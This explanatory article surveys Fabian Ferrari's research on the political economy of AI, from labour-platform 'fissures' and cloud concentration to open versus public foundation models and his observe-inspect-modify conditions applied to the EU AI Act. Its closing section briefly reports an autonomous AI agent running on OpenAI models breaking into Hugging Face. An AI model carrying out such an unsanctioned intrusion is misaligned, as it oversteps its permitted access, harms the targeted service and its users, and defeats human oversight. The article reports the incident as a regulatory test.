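# Fabian Ferrari on the political economy of AI and the power of foundation-model companies

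## Ferrari's career and early work on platform power

Fabian Ferrari is an assistant professor in Cultural AI at Utrecht University. He studies who owns the means of producing artificial intelligence and how public bodies can govern them. He took an MSc in Politics and Communication at the London School of Economics and then a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute, where he finished his thesis in 2022 under the internet geographer Mark Graham. From 2022 to 2024 he did postdoctoral research on AI governance in a project led by José van Dijck, a media scholar at Utrecht, and funded by her Spinoza Prize, the highest Dutch award in science. Utrecht's Centre for Digital Humanities reports in *New CDH affiliated member* that his focus has since shifted from regulating systems such as ChatGPT to supercomputers and Europe's capacity to develop its own AI models.

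Ferrari regularly writes with Van Dijck and Antal van den Bosch, a language technologist. The three advised the Dutch government together in 2023. According to Science|Business' *University of Utrecht researchers advise government on generative AI*, they argue that AI researchers and governance researchers jointly reach recommendations that neither group would work out alone. Ferrari also co-edited *Digital Work in the Planetary Market*, an open-access book from MIT Press. He now leads a project on public AI infrastructure, funded by a Veni grant from the Dutch research council, according to Utrecht University.

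### Who owns, who depends, who gains

Scholars who take a political-economy approach to AI ask who owns what, who depends on whom, and who gains. They are less concerned with how well a chatbot answers or whether it makes things up. In *The age of digital democracy*, a chapter for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies in Brussels, Ferrari (2024) applied this approach to the main public worry at the time, AI-written misinformation before the European elections. He thought the warnings were overblown and, worse, that they drew attention to the symptoms and away from the handful of companies that dominate the industry. The chapter is openly political and addresses "progressives" throughout, but readers of any politics can use its central analysis.

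Ferrari separates three layers in a generative AI system. The top layer is the application people type into, such as ChatGPT. The application runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that many applications can share. In the 2024 example, this was OpenAI's GPT-4. (EU law has a near-equivalent term, "general-purpose AI model".) The bottom layer is the computing infrastructure, in this case Microsoft's data centres. It supplies compute, the processing power needed to train a model and then to respond to each query. Most of that power comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. In his lecture slides *The Governance of Transformers* (2026), Ferrari puts OpenAI's stock of GPUs at more than a million.

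Once the layers are separated, the three questions have definite answers. OpenAI owned both the application and the model. Smaller companies paid OpenAI a fee to build products on GPT-4, and OpenAI could set the terms of use. Every ChatGPT answer was computed in a Microsoft data centre, so OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and Microsoft gained from wide use of the system. Ferrari concludes from this that infrastructure owners have no intrinsic economic interest in stopping "bad actors" from misusing the applications. The word "intrinsic" is important because a cloud company earns from harmful queries just as it does from harmless ones, but it also has a reputation to lose and regulators to fear.

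The layers matter in law too. In late 2023, representatives of France and Germany suggested exempting foundation-model providers from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which sets duties for the companies that build and use it. Ferrari objected that small firms in the application layer would then bear the burden of compliance, while the owners of the underlying models escaped it. The exemption failed. According to Ferrari's 2026 slides, model developers must now publish a summary of their training data, and the makers of the most capable models must also run evaluations and report incidents. One slide is titled "Who owns the means of LLM production?" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT), which is still the same question as in 2024.

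### Fissures in algorithmic power

Before turning to AI companies, Ferrari studied ownership and dependence in taxi work, food delivery and online freelancing. In *Fissures in algorithmic power*, Ferrari and Graham (2021) used digital labour platforms to question an assumption they found on both sides of a long debate about algorithms. Enthusiasts expected algorithms to make society more efficient, and critics showed them reinforcing racial bias and insecure work, but both took for granted that algorithmic control works.

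Digital labour platforms match customers with workers through software that a single company usually controls. Uber and Deliveroo sell work that must be done in a particular place, while Upwork lets clients hire freelancers who may live on another continent. On both kinds of platform, the company, the customer and the worker have little lasting relationship with one another, and Ferrari and Graham argue that algorithmic power substitutes for one. They define algorithmic power as the capacity of platform owners to steer what people do. Their main theoretical claim is that this power has a "double articulation", meaning that it works materially and discursively at once.

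The material half is the software, which assigns orders, sets prices and monitors the work. The discursive half is the language the company uses to describe the arrangement. Deliveroo gave its managers a list of approved phrases that replaced "employment contract" with "supplier agreement" for couriers. When the researchers asked a representative of one large transport platform about pay, the representative said "we don't pay our workers". By the company's account, customers paid the workers, and the workers paid the platform a fee for the introduction. Time spent waiting for an order did not count as working time. A study that Ferrari and Graham cite found that online freelancers spent an average of 16 unpaid hours a week looking for their next job.

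The code and the company's vocabulary reinforce each other. If the dispatch software is only a neutral matchmaker, then the courier is an independent contractor, and the company owes no sick pay, holiday pay or minimum wage. When wages go missing, the company can blame a glitch. But the code can also be evidence against the company's description of its workers. In a footnote, Ferrari and Graham mention courts in California, Poland, the Netherlands and Spain that had ruled platform workers to be employees, and they add that the workers' dependence on the matching software is a key element in such disputes.

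A "fissure", in their definition, is a moment in which an algorithm does not govern as intended. Workers open fissures in three ways.

The first, manipulation, means breaking the platform's rules. Uber drivers in Lagos used an app that faked GPS signals, so Uber's system recorded car movements that never happened and charged the passenger more. Drivers who do this risk losing their accounts, and sometimes prosecution.

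Subversion means exploiting a gap in the rules without breaking them. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, Uber and Lyft drivers switched off their apps together for a minute or two. With no cars available, the pricing software raised the fare, and the drivers came back online to collect it. A subtler danger here is that workers who study the scoring system closely enough to game it also come to accept it as the way work is run. One courier told the researchers about riding very fast and sometimes jumping red lights to reach the app's performance targets.

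Disruption is open, collective and aimed at changing the rules. Deliveroo had set up meeting points near popular restaurants, where riders waited so that orders would go out faster. In August 2016, when the company was moving riders to payment per delivery, riders who would otherwise never have met used those spots to talk about pay and organise against the change. A labour organiser told Ferrari and Graham that the meeting points had helped the riders build a collective identity. Such movements start quickly, often without a union, and also collapse quickly, partly because so many workers leave the job.

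The authors warn that the categories overlap, and the airport case is a clear example. It required many drivers to act at the same moment, so it resembles a very short strike. But unlike Deliveroo workers in 2016, the drivers made no demands and had good reason to keep quiet. After the press reported the trick, drivers warned one another not to talk about "Surge Club".

### How much the evidence carries

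Ferrari and Graham drew on a multi-year action research project, part of about a decade of research on platform work in Europe, Africa and Asia. They used interviews, surveys, focus groups, and workshops that put workers and platform managers in the same room. They also used other people's studies and press reports, and both the Lagos and the Washington examples come from the press. They claim that these practices exist but make no claim about how common they are.

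The few figures in the article come from other sources. In one survey of ride-hailing drivers in China, about 40% reported using bot apps, which accept or reject rides automatically, or registering their vehicle on several devices. In an Indonesian institute's survey of 516 platform workers, 81% of motorcycle and ride-hailing drivers reportedly manipulated orders to reach their targets. These figures suggest that manipulation was common, at least in those two countries in the late 2010s. They don't show how much money or freedom drivers gained from it, and Ferrari and Graham note that bot apps do not guarantee a higher income.

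A single fake GPS signal is enough to refute the strongest version of the view they oppose, that algorithms control workers completely. But they draw a broader conclusion, that algorithmic power is "inherently only ever partial". That could be true and still matter very little, since a platform that controls 99 rides out of 100 has partial power too. To judge whether fissures change the balance between workers and owners, we would need to know how large they are and how long they last, and the article measures neither.

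The paper does offer some clues about how long such tricks last. Platform companies built systems to detect modified apps and ran campaigns that encouraged drivers to report colleagues. Uber's engineers admitted that checking a car's true location works less well in regions with few trips, and that the black market adapts to new products. Ferrari and Graham call this an "ongoing cat-and-mouse-game without a clear winner". That seems to overstate the drivers' position. Ferrari and Graham follow none of their cases over time, and the two sides do not have the same tools. The company can change the software for every driver at once, whereas a trick like Surge Club works only while few people know about it, so drivers can't easily spread it or build on it.

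Upwork's software, for example, takes a screenshot of the freelancer's screen at a random moment in each ten-minute block. One worker told the researchers that once the screenshot has been taken, the rest of the block is free, which can mean up to nine minutes. If the timing is truly random, the average is five minutes, and a second random screenshot in each block would cut that to a little over three. Another worker watched YouTube on a second monitor that the software did not capture. Both tricks work only as long as Upwork considers them too minor to fix. They make the day more bearable but don't change pay, hours or the surveillance itself.

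Ferrari and Graham concede most of this. Fissures, they write, are "by no means equivalent to worker power", and they can damage solidarity, as when drivers inform on each other or when strikers in South Africa vandalised the bikes of couriers who had kept working. Their best evidence that disruption can hurt a platform is Uber's own statement to investors that the #DeleteUber campaign of 2017 led hundreds of thousands of people to stop using the app within days. But those were customers, and it is not obvious that drivers could do the same. (The episode also counts against the later claim that infrastructure owners have no economic reason to care about misuse. Companies do react when the public walks away.)

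### The Hollywood writers and the collective route

Workers can also try to write the rules themselves in a contract. In *New Special Issue on Generative AI Governance in iCS*, Kuai and Ferrari (2026) present a study of one such attempt from the journal issue they edited. The study, *Worker-Led AI Governance* by Rafael Grohmann, Andre Campos Rocha and Guilherme Guilherme, is about the Hollywood writers' strikes. In *From Hollywood to KatIA*, a keynote that draws on research with the screenwriters, Grohmann (2025) defines worker-led AI governance as workers' collective ability to shape how AI enters the workplace, or to refuse it. That ability rests on discursive, economic and institutional power.

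The 2023 strike had all three. More than 11,000 members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) stopped work for 148 days, according to Brookings' *Five Hollywood writers discuss AI's impact on their careers* (2024). They had a recognised union and a contract up for renewal. AI was not the main grievance at the outset. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a screenwriter who had helped the guild's AI working group recalls worrying that the subject would be dropped in favour of bigger issues.

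*Dream machine*, a 2026 report on the creative industries, summarises the terms on AI. Writers may use generative AI if they disclose it, but studios cannot make them use it. AI cannot receive a writing credit, and studios cannot use it as a reason to cut a writer's residuals, the payments for reuse of a work.

These gains have lasted. WGA (2026) reported that the guild's members ratified a new contract in April 2026, with 90.38% in favour, and that it runs to May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, the contract keeps every AI protection from 2023 and adds one. A studio that licenses writers' scripts for training a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which may then request talks, including about payment, though the contract sets no amount. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI, which is a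 fair description. Still, the writers kept their protections without a second strike. So did the actors, who ratified a four-year deal with AI protections in June, Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*.

It is harder to tell whether studios obey. *Dream machine* describes a "don't ask, don't tell" culture in which studios frequently lie about how much AI they use. Its examples are post-production, storyboards and visual effects, so they offer little direct evidence about the writers' clauses, but a rule that depends on disclosure is weak against an employer who conceals AI use. The guild at least has a contract to enforce, while a driver whose GPS trick stops working has no recourse.

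Many workers cannot take this route. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that freelancers, subcontractors and non-union staff may fall outside similar agreements at news organisations. For platform workers, the obstacle is the vocabulary that Ferrari and Graham analysed, since a company that insists it has no employees will also insist that it has nobody to bargain with. Even so, the Danish cleaning platform Hilfr reached an agreement with the trade union 3F in 2024, and in Spain union pressure helped produce the Riders Law, which applies to delivery platforms generally.

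Even the writers' contract has limited reach across the three layers, because it binds companies only as makers of film and television. Amazon, which Ferrari counts among the dominant providers of AI infrastructure, also pays residuals under the contract, but the terms govern how it treats writers, not how it runs its data centres. Grohmann contrasts worker power with a continuing dependence on AI value chains. The guild can stop a studio from forcing a writer to use a chatbot, but it has no say over who builds the model, what data they train it on, or whose chips they use.

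## How a few companies came to control AI production and public knowledge

Ferrari was writing about the ownership of chips and data centres before ChatGPT existed. By the early 2020s, critical scholars of technology broadly agreed that a handful of companies controlled the computing behind AI. In his doctoral thesis, *Forces of Neural Production* (2022), Ferrari accepted this view and asked, as a geographer, where the production of AI happens and who depends on whom. He returned to the thesis's framework in a 2023 journal article.

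### Scattered work inside someone else's computers

Geographers already used the term "global production network" for the cross-border arrangement behind a car or a pair of running shoes, and "lead firm" for the company that coordinates it. Toyota controls its factories and parts suppliers, while Nike controls the design, brand and sales and leaves the manufacturing to others. Both profit from differences between places, such as lower wages in some countries.

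Ferrari defines "neural production networks", his own term, as "geographically dispersed but computationally enveloped production arrangements powered by artificial neural networks". An artificial neural network is software that learns patterns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal weights. Nearly all current AI, including ChatGPT, runs on one. "Geographically dispersed" means that the workers, data and customers can be almost anywhere. "Computationally enveloped" means that they all depend on computing systems, which usually belong to somebody else. A shoe company could, if necessary, run its production network with paper and telephones, but training a neural network requires computers, so their owner has power over everyone else's work, wherever they do it.

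One of Ferrari's examples is a marketing agency that wants to make predictions from its social media data. It lacks the expertise and the machines, so it turns to the company that already stores its files. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell tools that choose and tune a model automatically. The agency could use one to make its own AI, but according to Ferrari it could not combine Amazon's model-building tool with storage from Google or Microsoft. An internal Google pricing document, which House Democrats published in 2020, suggests that such lock-in was deliberate. It discussed a discount on a bundle of data services because customers who used them all would find it "much harder" to leave.

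Ferrari concludes that these companies decentralise the production of AI while centralising its provision. Google, for instance, gives away TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks. Outsiders find and fix its bugs, and students learn it at university. TensorFlow also connects easily to the specialised chips that Google rents out, so Google can sell more computing as more people build AI.

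These companies also use profits from one business to fund the next. Cloud computing brought in 63.3% of Amazon's operating income in 2019. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, lost £477 million that year, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion in loans and interest. DeepMind also trained its models on Google's chips, at a price that neither company has published. A rival laboratory would have needed an owner that had its own data centres and was equally willing to absorb losses.

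Envelopment is one of three forces in Ferrari's thesis. Another is "sovereignty", by which he means the European Union's attempts to depend less on American computing. He thinks its power to do so is limited. The third is "hyperproduction", his word for the fast and easy creation of AI-generated media. He studied it through Unity Technologies and Epic Games, which make video game engines, the software that simulates a game's world. Developers also use these engines to train self-driving cars in simulated streets. Ferrari's own research therefore includes a sizeable exception to the technology giants' general control of AI production, because they cannot reproduce these engines and depend on much smaller companies for them.

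### The evidence behind the framework

Ferrari had planned to spend several months in Bangalore among the workers who label data for AI systems, and he had the visa, accommodation and funding when the pandemic stopped him. He also decided against formal interviews because he doubted he could win people's trust over video. The thesis therefore relies mainly on public documents, including technical papers, marketing material, legislation and press reports. He filled some of the gaps through online industry events and informal conversations with experts.

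Ferrari chose "paradigmatic cases", examples that make a wider phenomenon easier to see. He followed the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used the panopticon, a prison design that nobody had built, to explain modern surveillance. Ferrari's cases were the three American cloud companies, the EU's Digital Single Market Strategy and the two game-engine makers.

Ferrari's choice of companies was reasonable for developing a concept but poor for testing it. He picked Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they dominate the provision of computing, so his finding that they dominate it in similar ways is not very surprising. He left out Alibaba and Huawei because he had fewer English-language sources on them. Omitting them was practical in 2022, but it is a serious gap now that Chinese companies release some of the most capable models.

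### Project Maven, step by step

The thesis opens with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used neural networks to help analysts interpret drone and satellite images. Google's contract to work on it became public in March 2018.

The data came from the US Department of Defense. Before a neural network could learn from the images, people had to mark what was in them, and Google hired an outsourcing company to do this work. An executive of that company later said its workers "did not know that they were working for Google or for the military". Google supplied the modelling tools, including TensorFlow, and the computing power in its data centres. The images went from the Pentagon to those data centres, on to the outsourcing company and its annotators, and back again.

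Ferrari's opening chapters do not say where the annotators were, which is unfortunate in a work of geography, especially since he had once planned to study such workers. The annotators had the least say over terms because they did not know who the customer was and so could not object. Google's own staff did know, and about 4,000 of them signed a letter of protest, and Google gave up the contract.

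It is harder to say whether Google or the Pentagon had more power over the other. A Google spokesperson described the work as a pilot that provided open-source software, but leaked emails show that the company's business side expected annual revenue to grow from $15 million to $250 million. Ferrari concludes that even the Pentagon "cannot avoid relying on their services". The Pentagon does rely on the big technology companies as a group, but it could manage without Google. When Google withdrew, Microsoft declared its support for the military, and in 2019 it beat Amazon to a $10 billion cloud contract. The Pentagon cancelled that contract two years later and eventually divided its replacement among four companies. A customer of that size can make suppliers compete for its business, but it still has to choose from a very short list. The marketing agency has to choose from the same list and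 lacks the Pentagon's bargaining power.

### From public knowledge to closed models

Ferrari used DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an early example of a company profiting from public research. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a free repository whose contents were almost entirely funded by taxpayers. Google lent 128 of its chips, which would have cost an outside customer about $688,000 a week. In the thesis, Ferrari calls this a blatant case of privatising publicly funded work. The example is weak because DeepMind released the code in 2021 and put a large set of predictions into a free database.

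The charge fits large language models better. Ferrari repeated it with José van Dijck and Antal van den Bosch in *Foundation models and the privatization of public knowledge* (2023), a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. AlgoSoc (2023), a research programme that Van Dijck helps to lead, summarised the comment under the same title.

The case begins with training, in which a language model learns from text that other people wrote. Much of its knowledge comes from universities, public institutions and the volunteers who write Wikipedia. The company then keeps the model closed. The three authors looked at OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and found some information about the datasets but no full account of their composition or sources. They also noted that OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, had become partly a capped-profit company with Microsoft as a major investor. Finally, the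 company sells access to the model, including to universities, whose research helped make it useful.

"Privatization" is too strong a word for some of this. Wikipedia is still free after a company has trained a model on it, whereas the public no longer owns a railway after the government sells it. The training text also includes commercial books and journalism, which are not public knowledge.

The authors are more convincing about how closed models affect later research. According to AlgoSoc, they worry that outsiders cannot properly inspect, replicate or test the models, and that this could damage the integrity of public knowledge. A chemist who relies on a closed model cannot check which papers shaped its answer, or be sure of repeating the result after the company updates the model.

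Developers have not become much more open since 2023. Nobody can rebuild a model from the training-data summaries that EU law now requires. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* showing how the company's pretraining loss had fallen over time. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and lower is better. Kaplan was responding to a similar release by OpenAI, and he remarked that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. Outsiders can learn something about the pace of progress from such a curve, but they can't learn whose writing went into the model.

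### Why open is not the same as public

Ferrari, Van Dijck and Van den Bosch want foundation models to become both open and public. They call a model open if others can inspect it in detail and replicate it, and public if society treats it as a utility accessible to everyone.

A model can be open without being public, or public without being open. A developer might publish the code, training data and weights of a model so large that only a company with a data centre could run it. Researchers could study that model, so it would be open, but it would not be public because most people could not use it. A government might also give every citizen a free chatbot but keep its training data secret. That model would be public but not open, because nobody outside the government could check it.

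Most models called "open" do not fully meet the paper's definition of the term. They are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers the model learned in training. People can use these weights to run and modify the model, but they also need the training data and procedure to replicate it.

Ferrari and his co-authors called for closed models to be opened. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position by asking why so few people can make full use of models that are already open.

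Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can shut anyone out. Ordinary open-source software comes close, because a copy costs almost nothing and runs on a normal computer. A large model's weights are just as easy to copy, but the model needs GPUs every time it answers a question. It also needs staff to maintain it and further training to make it helpful, and companies often keep the methods for that training private. Tan and colleagues compare the situation to a library that is free to all but so vast that visitors must hire a private guide to find a book.

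They also point out that the popular open models come from companies, which can change the terms. In late May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and OLMo 2-7B, whose training data is openly available, had 29,000. Meta could stop releasing models at any time. Outsiders who improve a company's open models may also strengthen the big closed laboratories, much as volunteers improved TensorFlow for Google.

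The two proposals differ over institutions. A utility can be a private company under public rules, so the 2023 comment leaves room for private ownership. Tan and colleagues go further, calling for public money to pay for running models as well as training them, and for accountable bodies such as universities, national laboratories or non-profits to host and maintain them. They reply to those who would rather regulate the companies that rules can curb harm but do little to guarantee access.

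This account of the problem is better than the 2023 comment's, mainly because it covers what access costs. It overstates the difficulty of running small models, many of which run on a good laptop, although the authors rightly say that these lack the tools and regular updates of a commercial service. Their answer to the fear that public AI would be slow and wasteful is weaker. They cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, but three famous successes do not show how often public projects fail, and none of them had to match a new commercial rival every few months. They also concede that Meta would gain if the public paid for running open models, so public money meant to reduce the companies' power could partly end up subsidising them.

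### Is AI still concentrated in late 2026?

In the thesis, Ferrari predicted that the spread of neural networks would increase concentration as long as a few companies kept exclusive control of the specialised computing. Whether this has happened depends on the layer of AI production.

At the infrastructure layer, his numbers support him, but they are old. He used estimates from the research firm Gartner for rented computing worldwide:

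| Company | Share in 2019 | Share in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.6% | 40.8% |
| Microsoft | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| Alibaba | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| Google | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Huawei | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| All others | 22.1% | 19.8% |

Five companies held about 80% of the market in 2020, slightly more than the year before. These figures predate the ChatGPT boom and include ordinary storage and web hosting, so they don't show who controls AI computing in 2026. Google's 6% share also fits poorly with Ferrari's view that it is one of the three companies that dominate AI production. He argues that market share leaves out much of these companies' power because they also supply computing to themselves. That is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to disprove, because a low share no longer counts against it.

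The chip market complicates Ferrari's list of lead firms, which does not include Nvidia. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, but much of the industry, including the big cloud companies, also buys GPUs from Nvidia. Nvidia's position supports the general claim that a few companies control the hardware, but it also shows that the cloud giants depend on another company.

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes private power in AI as "more contested than policy discourse commonly assumes". In its view, a few mostly American firms appear to dominate frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, but the wider technology stack is more fragmented. CERRE thinks competition could spread power further as AI becomes a commodity. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, though CERRE states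 that they bear no responsibility for the contents. Fragmentation across the stack is compatible with Ferrari's view, because thousands of companies can compete in applications while most of them rent from the same few clouds.

Chinese open-weight models are stronger evidence against concentration at the model layer. In late 2026 the best of them are only some months behind the frontier. A company that can accept that delay can download a model and ignore the terms that OpenAI or Anthropic would set. But it still needs GPUs to run the model, and unless it owns enough, it will probably rent them from a cloud company. Free models therefore weaken the companies that sell models and may well bring business to those that sell computing, as TensorFlow did. Alibaba releases the Qwen family of open-weight models and also sells computing. It was already the third-largest cloud provider in 2020. Some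 of the power that American model companies lose may move to a Chinese infrastructure owner.

Better algorithms could also weaken concentration, because they let a laboratory reach the same capability with less computing. If ideas come to matter more than the size of the training run, owning the largest data centre will be a smaller advantage at the model layer than Ferrari assumed. Ideas also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, which may help explain why Chinese developers stay so close to the leaders.

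But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use chips. Even if a single training run becomes cheaper, a laboratory that can afford hundreds of failed experiments is still more likely to find the next improvement. Anthropic evidently thinks outsiders should know how laboratories allocate their chips, since its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes the allocation of compute one of three measures for tracking AI development.

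## Three conditions for governing generative AI

If a few companies control AI production, public bodies need ways to scrutinise those companies and their systems, and to require changes. In *Observe, inspect, modify* (2023), Ferrari, Van Dijck and Van den Bosch turn this need into three conditions for governing generative AI. Industrial observability means outsiders can follow the industry behind a system. Public inspectability means somebody can examine the system itself on the public's behalf. Technical modifiability means somebody can change it.

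Ferrari reworked the argument for *The Governance of Generative AI* (2025), a chapter in the Utrecht collection *Governing the Digital Society*. He finished the chapter in December 2023, when it was still unclear whether the EU would pass its AI Act or apply it to foundation models. The Act is now in force, so his demands can serve as a checklist for it.

### A thing that regulators can point to

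All three conditions presuppose that a generative AI system is a "regulatory object", a material thing that regulators can identify and govern. Ferrari uses older cases to show how much work it can take to identify such an object. German officials who wanted to stop manipulative high-frequency trading first had to separate the trading algorithm from the firm that used it and the platform it traded on. Regulators needed an agreed label and a standard detection test to trace genetically modified crops from farm to table.

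"ChatGPT" can mean an application, the model it runs on, or the whole service, including the data centres. A regulator has to specify which of these a rule covers, because a ban on the application alone would leave the same model available in other products.

The European Commission has since settled on the label "general-purpose" for models that can generate language and were trained using more than 10^23 FLOP, or individual calculations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The label is clear but hard to apply from outside, because only the developer can count the calculations in a training run. Regulators therefore depend on the developer's figure or on estimates. As algorithms improve, capable models could also fall below a fixed threshold.

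### Observing the industry

Ferrari pictures the three layers of a generative AI system as a tree, with the foundation model as the trunk. The computing infrastructure at the bottom depends on many more companies, nearly all of which an observer would miss by looking only at ChatGPT. He mentions chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD, the semiconductor firm TSMC, the server-farm assembler Supermicro, and the data-centre provider Equinix.

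Ferrari prefers "observability" to "transparency", following the scholars Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann. A company can publish one document and claim to be transparent, but observability requires continuous monitoring because developers constantly alter their models and users find new uses for them. He wants regulators, parliamentary committees and scientific institutions with machine-learning experts to do this monitoring. Companies have little reason to help, since secrecy helps them compete.

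The chapter renames this condition "analytical observability" and broadens it. In the original version, as AlgoSoc's *Observe, inspect, modify* (2023) presents it, the observer looks at the industry as a whole, including the relationship between applications and infrastructure. In the chapter, the observer also looks at a model's architecture, training data and training procedure. The older name is better, because once observation extends to training data, it overlaps with inspection and gives less attention to the question of who depends on whom, which distinguishes Ferrari's approach from most writing on AI transparency.

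### Inspecting and changing five layers

With Van Dijck and Van den Bosch, Ferrari divides a foundation model into five layers of information. For each layer, he asks what an inspector would look at, who could change it and why:

| Layer | What an inspector would see | Who can change it | Reason to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, images or video | The developer, before training | Less bias and harmful output; data protection |
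| Fine-tuning data | Dialogues and labelled text for a particular task | The company that adapts the model | Control over the adapted model; data protection |
| Architecture | A configuration file | The developer, or users of a trainable model | Smaller size, shorter training, less energy |
| Trained weights | A file of numbers | The developer, or users who train from scratch | None, in Ferrari's view |
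| Scripts | Code for training and for producing output | The developer, or users who train from scratch | Replication and retraining |

This is more useful than a general call for openness, because an inspector can ask for a named file. It also allows for degrees of openness. Ferrari borrows AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman's scale, which runs from fully closed models, through models people can query but not download, to fully open ones. Stanford researchers took their open model Alpaca offline over safety concerns, and Ferrari accepts that a closed model with robust safeguards may be preferable to an open one without them.

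Inspection can be "public" without being open to everyone. When Ferrari and his two co-authors advised the Dutch government, they recommended giving independent researchers access to "clearly defined layers of information", according to Science|Business.

Developers usually offer a model card instead, a document describing a model's data, biases and limits. Ferrari thinks OpenAI and Meta have published cards so thin that the omissions may have been deliberate. His own chapter unintentionally shows how hard it is for outsiders to check claims about training data. He writes that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on 45 terabytes of text, or about 300 billion words. That would be 150 bytes a word, but an ordinary English word takes about six. The larger figure probably describes raw web text before OpenAI filtered it, which a reader with access to the dataset could quickly check.

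Developers can remove harmful material from a model's training data, or mask gendered names and pronouns to reduce bias, but once the model is trained, they have to train it again for such changes to take effect. Fine-tuning data, the smaller set used to adapt a trained model to a task such as answering medical questions, is easier to replace. Ferrari wants both users and regulators to be able to change all of it.

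Ferrari sees no reason to modify the trained weights, because editing them by hand would probably damage the model. That is true of hand-editing, but fine-tuning also changes the weights. Developers use it to add safeguards and other people use it to remove them, so regulators should not ignore the weights.

The modifiability condition also does not specify whose values the changes serve. China requires labels on AI-generated content and forbids people to remove them. Ferrari calls this use of watermarking a form of censorship, but he thinks the same technique could support democratic oversight in Europe, as long as OpenAI and Google do not decide how it works.

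Ferrari contrasts AI with aircraft, whose parts regulators approve before a plane enters the market. A developer can keep changing an AI model after release, so a single approval soon goes out of date. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) suggests an alternative from medical device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration can agree in advance which changes a manufacturer may make to a device, and only changes outside that range need a new review. An agreement for an AI model could specify capability thresholds and evaluation methods. AI companies already have safety policies of roughly this kind, but they enforce the policies themselves.

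The three conditions are of little use separately. A regulator who can map the industry but cannot inspect a model learns only who owns what. One who can test a model but cannot order changes can only publish a warning, which is why *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes testing tools without institutional authority as "only partial protection". The power to order changes achieves little unless the regulator knows which company controls the faulty layer.

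### One model under the AI Act

Suppose OpenAI releases a new flagship model in Europe in December 2026. The company's obligations begin before training. In his 2026 lecture, Ferrari advised developers to document their data sources "from day one", because retroactive compliance is tricky, and to respect websites that opt out of data mining. Under Article 53 of the Act, OpenAI must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and prepare documentation for authorities and companies that build on the model.

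Because OpenAI's model is among the most capable, Article 55 also requires evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity measures. These are meant to address "systemic risks", the EU's term for large-scale harms. After release, OpenAI must keep reporting to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

The Act does more for inspectability than for the other two conditions. Officials can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model themselves under Article 92, with access to source code if necessary. A panel of 60 independent experts supports these officials, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The public can read only a summary of the training data, so a novelist might learn that OpenAI used books but not whether it used hers.

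The Act also makes models modifiable, at least in principle. Article 93 lets the AI Office order corrective measures. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the office can have a model taken off the market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ferrari complained in 2023 that the draft did not say how anyone would enforce changes to a foundation model. The Act now makes clear who can order a change, though the company's engineers will usually decide which layer to alter.

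Of the three conditions, the Act does least for observability. Lisanne Hummel, in another chapter of *Governing the Digital Society*, criticised the draft Act for focusing on how people apply AI in particular sectors while neglecting the power of the large technology companies that develop it. The duties for general-purpose models partly address this criticism because they apply to developers. But they don't require OpenAI to disclose what it pays its cloud suppliers or on what terms it could leave them.

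Ownership nevertheless affects who enforces the rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would therefore supervise ChatGPT, while a national regulator would normally supervise a start-up's chatbot running on the same OpenAI model.

The timetable for general-purpose models has not changed despite political pressure to delay the Act. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, fines become possible only in August 2027, according to Particle.news' *EU AI Act Transparency Rules for ChatGPT and Gemini Take Effect*. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, did not change when enforcement starts. It postponed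 the separate rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

### The first enforcement test

In July 2026, shortly before the EU's new AI Act enforcement powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) called it the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act, so the dispute may be partly about timing.

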